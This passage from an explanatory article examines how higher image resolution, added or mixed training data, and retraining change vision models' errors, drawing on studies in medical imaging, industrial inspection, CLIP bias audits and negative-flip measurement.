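Increasing the resolution further, to 1,024 pixels, rarely helped. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested 15 combinations of network, starting weights and collection, and only two improved significantly, by 0.7 and 1.0 points. Some became much worse. On the collection that Sabottke and Spieler had used, the score of a ViT that started from DINOv2, a set of weights learned from unlabelled photographs, fell from 80.0 to 73.4. With weights from DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, which Meta had adapted to high-resolution images, the same architecture's score fell only from 81.3 to 81.0. The images and resolution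 were the same, so the larger loss cannot be due to the extra pixels alone.

In *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025), training from scratch at high resolution did not produce useful internal representations. Training first at 224 pixels and then continuing from those weights at up to 512 pixels produced useful representations and improved results on later tasks. A poor training schedule may therefore explain why a high-resolution upgrade fails.

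Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no significant benefit for children and concluded that results for adults should not be assumed to apply to them. That caution is sensible, but the data don't show that children's X-rays respond differently. The median gain was 0.74 points for children and 1.05 for adults, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.2 points in each children's result. The children's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, bronchitis or bronchiolitis, or no finding, so the study did not test children for the small focal lesions whose detection improved most in adults.

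The resolution at which gains level off depends on the task. In *Optimal matrix size of chest radiographs for computer-aided detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues trained two networks to locate lung nodules and masses. Both did best at 896 pixels, well above the best sizes that Sabottke and Spieler found for classifying whole images.

The benefit of higher resolution also depends on how the images were saved. *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis* describes a system that screens for lung disease caused by dust. Increasing the resolution from 256 to 512 pixels raised its accuracy from 90% to 95% with images in DICOM, the standard medical format, but only from 87% to 89% with JPEG files. JPEG compression usually discards fine detail, which may explain the smaller gain, although the validation set had only 495 patients.

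### Better outlines but worse detection in factories

The clearest evidence that some errors can increase while others decrease comes from industrial inspection. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the car parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, compares methods of anomaly detection. Defective parts are rare and varied, so most of these methods learn only from images of flawless parts and then look for deviations. They produce an anomaly map, which scores how unusual each pixel looks, and a single score for the whole image.

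The team trained eight methods at 128, 256 and 512 pixels on twelve products from three datasets:

- a subset of Real-IAD, with eight products that have small defects made in a laboratory;
- BTAD, with three products from real production, one of which has unusually large defects;
- VAD, with one product and more than 20 types of real defects.

The three main measures were image-level AUC, pixel-level F1 and PG2. The first is the AUC of the whole-image scores. The second measures how well the map outlines the defects, at the threshold that gives the best result. It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of defective pixels the model marks, *FP* the number of normal pixels it marks and *FN* the number of defective pixels it misses. PG2 is the share of good parts the system passes when its threshold is set to miss 2% of the defective ones. It indicates how much work the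 system could save human inspectors.

| Method | Image AUC, 256 → 512 pixels | Pixel F1, 256 → 512 pixels | PG2, 256 → 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (PtC) | 91.6 → 94.1 | 44.2 → 57.3 | 40.9 → 60.0 |
| Reverse distillation (RD) | 90.7 → 82.5 | 49.8 → 55.9 | 44.7 → 41.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 → 88.9 | 49.0 → 52.9 | 44.4 → 37.2 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 → 89.6 | 14.3 → 17.1 | 37.1 → 44.0 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 → 86.0 | 20.6 → 33.4 | 38.4 → 40.2 |
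| SimpleNet | 80.7 → 81.1 | 35.3 → 39.6 | 31.4 → 33.1 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 → 78.3 | 42.2 → 34.9 | 28.2 → 15.9 |
| GLASS | 86.3 → 89.2 | 44.2 → 53.0 | 28.8 → 37.1 |

Seven of the eight methods outlined defects better at 512 pixels, but three of those seven became worse at separating defective parts from good ones. PatchCore, which stores features of flawless parts and compares each patch of a new image with them, improved on every measure. Its gains are probably smaller than the table suggests, because the separate results for the three datasets average only 93.0 for image AUC and 51.0 for PG2 at 512 pixels. At that size, it also used only a quarter of the training images for the larger datasets so that it would fit into memory.

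Reverse distillation trains a student network to reproduce the features that a pretrained teacher network extracts from flawless parts. Where the student fails on a new image, the map shows an anomaly. Results by dataset explain much of its apparent contradiction:

| Dataset | Image AUC, 256 → 512 pixels | Pixel F1, 256 → 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Real-IAD subset | 93.2 → 94.9 | 41.1 → 51.3 |
| BTAD | 94.3 → 82.8 | 58.5 → 60.6 |
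| VAD | 84.7 → 69.8 | no pixel labels |

The image and pixel averages cover different data because VAD has no pixel labels and counts only towards the image average. VAD accounts for about 5 of the 8.2 points that the method lost in image AUC. Both measures improved on the small defects of Real-IAD.

On BTAD, however, detection became worse while outlining became slightly better. This is possible because the measures treat errors differently. Image scores typically depend on the highest values in the anomaly map, so one bright speck can make a good part look defective. Suppose a model marks all 10,000 pixels of a dent, but also puts a 20-pixel speck on each of 50 flawless parts. The specks add only 1,000 wrong pixels, which leaves the F1 score at 95%. But if every speck is brighter than the dent, all 50 flawless parts rank as more suspicious than the dented one.

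Baitieva and colleagues instead propose that the feature extractor does not process some large defects properly at 512 pixels. The losses on BTAD and VAD are consistent with this, as is the effect of a fixed receptive field. But PatchCore used the same extractor and improved slightly on both datasets, so higher resolution does not always harm the detection of large defects. A model that missed the largest defects entirely should also mark far fewer defective pixels correctly, yet the F1 score on BTAD rose. However, the BTAD figures are averages over three products, so detection may have worsened on one product while outlines improved on another.

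The anomaly detector in *UMIAD-EGMF* did worst at 512 pixels on breast ultrasound, brain MRI and head CT images. It did best at 256 pixels on the ultrasound and MRI images and at 128 on the head CT images, which had larger lesions. The paper attributes the decline to extra noise at high resolution, but a receptive field too small for the lesions could produce a similar pattern.

The factory results also show why image AUC alone is a poor guide to an upgrade. For DRAEM, a model that learns from artificial defects, AUC on BTAD rose from 89.6 to 90.8 when the images grew from 256 to 512 pixels. But its PG2, the percentage of good parts that could skip manual inspection if the factory accepted 2% missed defects, fell from 55.9 to 23.9.

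### Satellite images and lidar

In satellite images, resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long spans 9 pixels at 50 centimetres per pixel and 15 pixels at 30 centimetres. But if memory limits the model to crops of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each crop covers a square only 300 metres wide at 30 centimetres, instead of 500. The model receives more detail of each car but less of the surrounding roads and buildings, and those surroundings can help it distinguish a car from a similar object on a roof.

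Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and its resolution depends on the angle between neighbouring beams. If the beams are an angle *δ* apart (in radians), an object of height *h* at distance *d* receives about *h*/(*dδ*) rows of points. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres receives about 5 rows if the beams are 0.4° apart and about 10 if they are 0.2° apart. At 10 metres, the same pedestrian receives about 24 and 49. Halving the angle doubles the distance at which a pedestrian receives a given number of rows, so the benefit is likely to be largest for distant people, who had few points before. This calculation gives only the amount of information available, so finding out how many fewer pedestrians a detector misses requires retraining it and testing it with the actual sensor.

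### Is the sharper version safer?

Whether to prefer a model trained at higher resolution depends on which errors cause harm. A hospital has good reason to choose a model trained at 512 pixels over one trained at 224 for finding small lung lesions, but almost no reason to do so for detecting enlarged hearts. Even for small lesions, as with CAD4TB, a higher AUC does not guarantee fewer misses at the hospital's existing threshold.

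A model trained at higher resolution can also get images wrong that a lower-resolution model got right. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, trained separate copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet at five image sizes. The 192-pixel copy corrected the 96-pixel copy's errors on 12.5% of all test images but made new errors on 5.2%. New errors were no less common when the resolutions were closer, at 5.5% compared with the 128-pixel copy and 6.0% compared with the 160-pixel copy. Much of the loss may therefore come from training a new network, whatever its resolution.

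Wang and colleagues also trained a single network on all five sizes at once, sharing most of its parameters between them. The share of images that it got right at 96 pixels but wrong at 192 was only 3.8%. It was more accurate than the separate copies at the four larger sizes but less accurate at 96 pixels. A manufacturer that trains one model for both old and new cameras could face a similar trade-off and give customers with the old camera a worse system. The team avoided this loss by also training the network to match a weighted combination of its own predictions at all five sizes. It then made fewer errors than the separate copies at 96 pixels on images classified correctly at a larger size.

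## What does more training data improve, and what can it make worse?

Adding more training images of the same kind usually lowers a vision model's average error, though each addition tends to help less than the last. Images from a new source can help the model handle a wider range of cases, but they can also make it worse at some it used to handle well.

### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number of training examples, *n*. The usual formula is

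error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*.

The constant *c* is the error that would remain however many more examples of the same kind developers added, for instance because some images are ambiguous. More data can reduce the rest of the error, *a* × *n*^(−*b*), where *a* sets its overall size and *b* sets how fast it shrinks. If *b* is 0.3, doubling the training data removes about 19% of this reducible error, and halving the reducible error takes about ten times as much data. A model with an error of 6%, of which *c* accounts for 2 percentage points, would then need about ten times as many images to reach 4%.

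The formula describes only part of the curve. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), models learn little from very small training sets, then improve as the formula describes, and finally reach an error floor that wrong labels can help create. *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) uses the same three regions to simulate the performance of image classifiers. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) found that when developers train a model on one task and use it for another, the floor partly reflects the difference between the tasks. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews exceptions in which performance gets worse with more data, and concludes that no single formula fits every learning curve.

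Rare cases may explain why the curve flattens so slowly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares two idealised worlds. The error falls exponentially as the training set grows if all situations are equally common, but follows a power law, like the formula above, if a few are common and a great many are rare. This is because a situation with probability *p* has a chance of about *e*^(−*pn*) of being missing from *n* random examples. In a training set of 10,000 images, a situation that occurs once in 100 is almost certain to appear. The chance of being missing is 37% for a situation that occurs once in 10,000 images and 90% for one that occurs once in 100,000. As the training set grows, a larger share of the remaining errors therefore comes from rare situations.

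### A lower average with a worse slice

A learning curve normally describes average error over a fixed mix of test cases. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) states the underlying assumption that training and test examples come from the same dataset in the same way. The overall error is the average of the slices' errors, weighted by each slice's share of the test cases, so a slice with a small share has little effect on the total.

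Suppose that 95% of cases are common and 5% belong to a rare slice, such as pedestrians at night. A developer adds a large batch of daytime images and retrains the model, with these results on 10,000 test cases:

| | Cases | Old error rate | New error rate | Old errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 9,500 | 4% | 3% | 380 | 285 |
| Rare slice | 500 | 10% | 20% | 50 | 100 |
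| All cases | 10,000 | 4.3% | 3.85% | 430 | 385 |

The overall error falls by about a tenth while the error on the rare slice doubles. At least 50 of the errors on the rare slice must be negative flips, meaning cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The slice could get much worse without raising the overall error above its old value, which would happen only if the slice's error rate passed 29%.

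The mix of cases again determines which version makes fewer errors. In this example, the new version is better overall only where fewer than one in eleven cases (about 9%) is rare. A carmaker could therefore correctly report an improvement on its own test set and still sell a worse system to customers who mostly drive at night.

Adding images can make a model less accurate on rare cases because it uses the same parameters for rare and common cases. Training adjusts those parameters to lower the average error on the training data, and an adjustment that improves results on thousands of common images may worsen them on a few rare ones. How this happens depends on what the developer adds.

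### When the source gives away the label

Combining two sources can create a misleading cue even if every label is correct. In MIMIC, a public collection of chest X-rays, 6.8% of images have a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of images from each, and the model learns only to recognise the collection, giving every MIMIC image a higher score than every NIH image. About 84% of the images with a pneumonia label come from MIMIC, compared with 49% of those without one, so the model's AUC on the combined set is 0.5 + (0.84 − 0.49)/2, or about 0.68. Within either collection, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

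This is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not reflect a real connection. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often adding a hospital's images causes such harm. They used four public chest X-ray collections, treating each as one hospital, and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained a network on one hospital's images, then retrained it with a second hospital's images added. They tested both versions on new images from both hospitals.

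Compton and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (patients with and without the disease at each of two hospitals). Adding training images from the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit in the other comparisons had come from having more images.

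The changes within groups suggest that the networks often used the shortcut. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, the shortcut correctly classifies sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and misclassifies everyone else. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a loss, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others. Networks can also detect the cue easily. One trained to identify the source from the central 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray distinguished two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

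However, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, so these networks are hardly comparable to a carefully tuned medical product. Some of the losses may also come from leaving the decision threshold unchanged. Adding training data from a hospital with little disease tends to lower a model's scores overall, so fewer sick patients exceed the threshold.

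### Adding only positive cases

Cancers are rare in screening data, so a developer may want to add more from other sources. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tried this with 5,997 examinations from a Canadian screening programme, of which 149 were suspicious. They added abnormal mammograms from two public collections, CMMD (from China) and CBIS-DDSM (digitised film). All the normal images still came from Canada. They tested every version of the model on the same Canadian examinations with the same threshold.

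| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian images only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| With CMMD abnormal cases | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| With CBIS-DDSM abnormal cases | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

In the enlarged training set, every image from the outside collections was abnormal, so the model could label these images correctly just by recognising their source. Identical preprocessing did not remove the differences between sources. When Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues retrained the classifier to identify which collection an image came from, it separated the three collections almost perfectly. They conclude that the added cases pushed the model towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

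That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from others. A model can contain information about the source without using it to detect cancer. The additions also changed the mix of positive cases. The training set had only about 104 suspicious Canadian examinations, while CMMD covers 1,775 patients. Each training batch contained exactly 20 positive images, most of which would have been Canadian before the additions and foreign afterwards. The labels also differed, because "suspicious" in the screening data meant that a reader had recalled the woman, whereas the outside cases were lesions that doctors had biopsied.

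The team trained only a small final part of the network, which may have prevented it from learning features that work for all three sources. The test set also had only about 30 suspicious examinations. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to add positive cases without matching negative ones.

### Conflicting labels and shrinking shares

Differences in labelling rules between sources can cause harm even if a model cannot tell which source an image came from. If the model is trained to output probabilities, its output for similar images moves towards the average of their labels, weighted by the number of images from each source. Suppose one hospital always labels a certain faint shadow as pneumonia and a second never does. If the second supplies twice as many such images, the model's score for the shadow moves towards one third. At a threshold of 0.5, the system stops reporting the shadow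 as pneumonia, even though the first hospital wants it reported.

If a model trained on images from two hospitals can tell which hospital an image came from, it may learn a separate rule for each. Its performance at both would look good, but its behaviour at a third hospital would depend on which of the two the new images resembled.

Adding a large source of training data also reduces the original source's share. If one hospital supplies all 1,500 training cases and three others then add 1,500 each, the first hospital's share falls from 100% to 25%. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes this as a trade-off, because a larger training set improves a model but a growing difference between the training data and the data the model is used on makes it worse.

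They tested the idea on intensive care patient records from 12 hospitals, not on images, by training models to predict which patients would die. For one hospital, a model trained only on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding an equally large sample from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842.

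Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of two hospitals' records by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. The more easily it succeeded, the less similar they considered the hospitals. This measure had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, so it is a weak guide to any single decision. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with how well the model worked. The type of model mattered too. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

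Effects on subgroups were harder to predict. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 58.3% to 83.3% at one hospital, but lowered it from 75.0% to 50.0% at the other. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. With 400 test patients per hospital, some subgroups would have been very small.

More recent work on intensive care data suggests that a shrinking share of the data does not fully explain why a rare group suffers. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), researchers added 1,000 records to a hospital's original 1,000. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. Adding data from the same hospital could also make a subgroup's results worse. Across the hospitals, the amount of added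 data about a subgroup did not usefully predict whether its results would improve. Chance variation in small groups may explain some of these results, but a developer still cannot assume that collecting more images of an underserved group will reduce its error rate.

### Larger web datasets and demographic errors

Developers of image-text models often get more data by collecting more from the web. CLIP, a type of model introduced by OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions and can then choose which of several descriptions best fits a new image. Independent developers have trained CLIP models on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and on LAION-2B, which has about two billion.

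Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared models with the same architecture trained on each dataset. They had each model choose one of eight descriptions for each of 597 standardised portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. One description was "human being", and the other seven were offensive labels that OpenAI had used in its own test, including "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the results for the largest architecture, ViT-L-14.

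| Group | Labelled "criminal", 400M → 2B | Change in "human being" (points) | Change in "suspicious person" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% → 77.4% | +1.1 | −65 |
| Latino men | 1.9% → 71.2% | +5.8 | −75 |
| White men | 8.1% → 61.3% | −2.2 | −52 |
| Asian men | 0.0% → 28.8% | +50 | −79 |
| Black women | 21.2% → 41.3% | −15 | −4.8 |
| Latina women | 3.6% → 39.3% | −41 | +5.4 |
| White women | 2.2% → 23.3% | −56 | +34 |
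| Asian women | 0.0% → 7.0% | +11 | −18 |

The model used the "criminal" label more often for every group, with the largest increases for Latino and Black men. For these men, it mainly replaced "suspicious person". The share of Black men labelled "human being" hardly changed, while the share of White women given that label fell by 56 points. The larger dataset therefore made offensive labels more common for some groups and changed which offensive label the model used for others.

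Smaller models changed in the opposite direction. In ViT-B-32, which is about a third the size, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" fell from 99.5% to 79.6% with the larger dataset, and the share of Latino men fell from 98.1% to 51.0%. The effect of a larger dataset can therefore depend on the model trained on it.

These results do not prove that dataset size itself caused the changes. The curators of LAION-400M discarded image-caption pairs with a similarity score below 0.30, but lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for the larger dataset, so its filtering was also looser. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and training length probably played a role, and that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results. The test also forces the model to choose between eight descriptions, which few real applications would do. The test still shows how much a model's errors can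 change between versions that users might consider interchangeable.

In an earlier audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), average accuracy did not reveal such changes. When the training data grew from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5%, but the average score for "criminal" on portraits of Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

Later studies support the link between training data and bias but do not settle the role of size. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that the size of a CLIP model's dataset predicts how closely the structure of its biases about faces resembles the structure of human biases. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers datasets of 12 million to 5 billion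 image-text pairs and finds that the pretraining data predict bias.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines the people in the dataset's images. About 42% are men and 35% are women. About 28% are labelled White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group, although more than half have no clear label for race. Collecting more web images in the same way would do little to correct these imbalances.

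### The case for more varied data

Training on more varied data is also one of the best-supported ways to make a model robust, meaning that it keeps working when the images change. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that researchers built to match the original. OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on more varied data, lost only about 6.

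*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the variety of its images, the use of captions in training, the use of text descriptions when classifying, and the mathematical training objective. In one experiment, the researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the captions and another on ordinary category labels for the same images. The captions did not make the model more robust, and the researchers concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images was the main cause.

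Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on changed images minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. Researchers have found that removing a random part of the training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. Adding more images of the same kind therefore makes a model more accurate on both familiar and changed images, but narrows the gap between the two no more than would be expected from its higher ImageNet score. Greater variety in the training images can narrow the gap further.

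Mixing data sources does not automatically combine their strengths. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources, including Wikipedia, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while models trained on images from Reddit were the most robust to objects in unusual positions and settings.

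When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million image-text pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, its effective robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs also gave an intermediate result. A developer who adds a weaker source may therefore lose some of the robustness that the better source provided. The larger mixture did not necessarily make the model less accurate, because effective robustness is measured relative to ImageNet accuracy.

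*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that look for glaucoma, an eye disease. Researchers trained the networks on one or two of three datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of training. Training on two gave an average AUC of 0.695, which was 0.048 lower than training on the better one alone and 0.034 higher than training on the worse one alone. A developer may not know in advance which dataset is better, so combining them can still be a sensible precaution. Combining them did not help on the hardest dataset, where the AUC was about 0.49, no better than guessing, whether the networks were trained on one dataset or two.

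### When a new source helps

Whether a new data source helps depends largely on whether the patterns the model learns from it still hold in use. Images of the same disease taken under other conditions help the model distinguish signs of the disease from effects of the scanner. But if the scanner used predicts the label, the model can perform better on its training data without learning more about the disease.

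Compton and colleagues' results fit this distinction. For most diseases, adding a hospital's data did more harm the rarer the disease was at that hospital relative to the original one. Task difficulty may also matter. Adding data nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart, but seldom for pneumonia. An enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so a network may be less likely to rely on a shortcut.

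Compton and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common at both. This balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, and in 33 of them the result was better than with one hospital alone. But balancing discards data, and it reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital's data had helped.

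When the number of training images was held constant, adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons. That fell to 16% when the data were balanced so that disease was equally common in the images from both hospitals. The correlation between hospital and disease therefore seems to explain much of the harm, but it cannot explain all of it, since balancing leaves differences in labelling rules, patients and image quality.

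If a hospital wants a model to work on a new scanner, the safest training data to add is probably images from that scanner of both sick and healthy patients, labelled under the hospital's own rules. Adding a larger collection of cancer images from elsewhere can reduce the number of cancers the system finds, as the Canadian experiment shows.

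## Can a more accurate version fail on cases the old one got right?

A new version of an image classifier almost always gets some images wrong that the old version got right, even if it is more accurate overall. Retraining the same network on the same images is enough to change which images it misclassifies. To judge an upgrade, a developer therefore needs to know how many new errors retraining alone would have caused.

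### Counting flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure the problem with the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of all test cases that are negative flips:

NFR = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**(old answer = *y* and new answer ≠ *y*).

Here *N* is the number of test cases, *y* is the correct answer to each, and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the fraction of test cases that the old version gets wrong and the new one gets right.

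The two rates determine the change in accuracy. The old version's correct answers consist of the cases that both versions get right plus the negative flips. The new version's correct answers consist of the same shared cases plus the positive flips. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared cases, which leaves

change in accuracy = PFR − NFR.

Suppose accuracy on 10,000 images rises from 90% to 92% through 500 positive and 300 negative flips:

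| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The PFR is 5% and the NFR is 3%, which accounts for the increase of 2 percentage points in accuracy. But 200 positive flips and no negative ones would give the same increase, and so would 1,000 positive and 800 negative flips. In the last case, the new version would have corrected every old error, and all 800 of its own errors would be new. Distinguishing between these upgrades requires both versions' answers to the same images, because the published accuracy figures would be the same for all three.

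### Flips from retraining alone

A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the seed influences which set training produces. The resulting networks classify most clear images the same way but can give different answers for an image near the boundary between two categories.

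Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. The two models had nearly identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of images the first model got right and the second got wrong, was 6.44%. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that is about 3,200 new errors, with almost as many corrections. Two copies of the larger ResNet-152 both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies an NFR of about 5.2%.

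These rates are still far lower than they would be if the two networks' errors were unrelated. In that case, the expected NFR would be the old version's accuracy multiplied by the new version's error rate, or 21.1% for the two ResNet-18 networks. Yan and colleagues divide the actual NFR by this figure to get the relative NFR, which is 30.5%. The same calculation for ResNet-152 gives about 31%. The errors overlap because some images are hard for every copy, but the overlap is far from complete.

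Small differences in accuracy between seeds are also weak evidence of which network is better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of seeds whose accuracy differed by more than 1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The paper argues that nearly all of this variation comes from the limited size of the test set, so a seed that scores higher on it should not be expected to do better on new images.

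The NFR between two copies of a model trained with different seeds is the baseline for judging an upgrade. If retraining the old version produces an NFR of 6%, an NFR of 6% after a change of camera is no evidence that the camera caused the errors. For example, the NFRs between Wang and colleagues' copies of ResNet-18 at different resolutions were 5.2% to 6.0%, no higher than the rate from changing the seed alone.

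The baseline has limits. More accurate networks have fewer errors that retraining can shift to different cases, so a developer should compare relative rates or also retrain the new version several times. An overall NFR that matches the baseline can also hide a concentration of new errors in one slice of the data. Nor does matching the baseline make new errors harmless, since a missed cancer harms the patient whether it results from a new scanner or a new random seed.

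### Changes of architecture and data

Yan and colleagues then measured the flips caused by real upgrades. In the table, the positive flips and relative rates are calculated from the published error rates and NFRs. For the last row, the paper gives a relative NFR of 19.47%, which does not match its other figures.

| Change | Error rate, old → new | Positive flips | Negative flips | Relative NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
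| Retraining ResNet-18 | 30.24% → 30.29% | 6.39% | 6.44% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% → 25.85% | 9.28% | 4.89% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% → 22.86% | 11.41% | 4.03% | 25.3% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.58% → 23.65% | 8.91% | 3.98% | 23.6% |

All three upgrades corrected many more errors than they introduced, but moving to ResNet-50 still introduced more than one new error for every two it corrected. The relative rates of new errors are slightly below the retraining baseline. Most of the new errors could therefore come from training another network rather than from a specific weakness in the larger architecture or the added data.

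Even very large improvements do not eliminate negative flips. Replacing AlexNet, a 2012 network, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate, but about 3% of the images were still negative flips.

Adding categories had a stronger effect. When Yan and colleagues extended a network from 500 categories to 1,000, the NFR on images from the original 500 was 8.05%. The new network had more possible labels for each image, so it might mislabel a cat as one of the newly added dog categories, an error the old network could not make.

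When the number of training images was doubled, continuing to train the old network instead of starting again lowered the negative flip rate only from 3.98% to 3.28%, and raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.92%. It is also hard to predict which images will flip. Negative flips tended to occur on images for which an ensemble of networks gave uncertain predictions, but many images with equally uncertain predictions did not flip.

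### Robustness can regress too

A model can also lose its resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness negative flip as an image on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The researchers compute the attack separately for each model, with the same limit on how much it may alter the image.

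Researchers attacked seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,000 test images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became newly vulnerable. In one such replacement, the attack's success rate fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, because about 7.2% of the images became secure while 6.3%, or 126 images, became vulnerable.

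"Secure" here means only that one attack algorithm failed, and a stronger attack might succeed. The seven models also come from different research projects, so replacing one with another differs from updating a single model. Still, the results show that a better average robustness score does not guarantee that every previously secure image stays secure.

### What it costs to reduce flips

The most direct remedy is distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another. Ordinary distillation would also teach the new version the old version's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore propose focal distillation, which adds the following penalty to the usual training loss for each image:

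[*α* + *β* × **1**(old answer = *y*)] × *D*.

*D* is the distance between the two versions' outputs. The weight *α* applies to every image, and *β* is added for images that the old version gets right. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, matching the old version on those images counts six times as much as matching it on the others.

For two ResNet-18 networks, this reduced the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The results depend on the balance between the weights. Applying the penalty only to images the old version got right left the NFR at 5.25%, and raising *β* to 20 increased both the NFR and the error rate.

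Distillation can increase total errors much more in a large upgrade. When Yan and colleagues changed the architecture and added training data at the same time, a new version trained without distillation had an error rate of 23.81% and a negative flip rate (NFR) of 3.56%. One form of focal distillation lowered the NFR to 2.34% but raised the error rate to 28.56%. For every 100 images, it prevented about 1.2 new errors but led to nearly five more errors overall, probably because the old version was too weak to be a good teacher.

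Focal distillation can also undermine security. When Angioni and colleagues applied it to models that were already robust, on average negative flips fell by 1.58 percentage points, but the share of images vulnerable to attack rose by 15.14 points. Distillation itself may not be the main cause, since this training used only unaltered images. Adding adversarial examples reduced the rise to 4.38 points.

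The team's own method also uses adversarial examples, but trains the model to imitate the more robust new version on all images and the old version only on images where it withstood the attack. This nearly preserved average robustness, as the share of vulnerable images rose by 0.29 points. It lowered ordinary negative flips by 1 point but robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points, so it mostly prevents further harm.

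Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs the system averages. Averaging cancels some of the random variation between training runs. With 16 copies of ResNet-18 in both the old and the new ensemble, the NFR was 1.70%. As Yan and colleagues added networks, the error rate soon stopped improving, but the NFR continued to fall.

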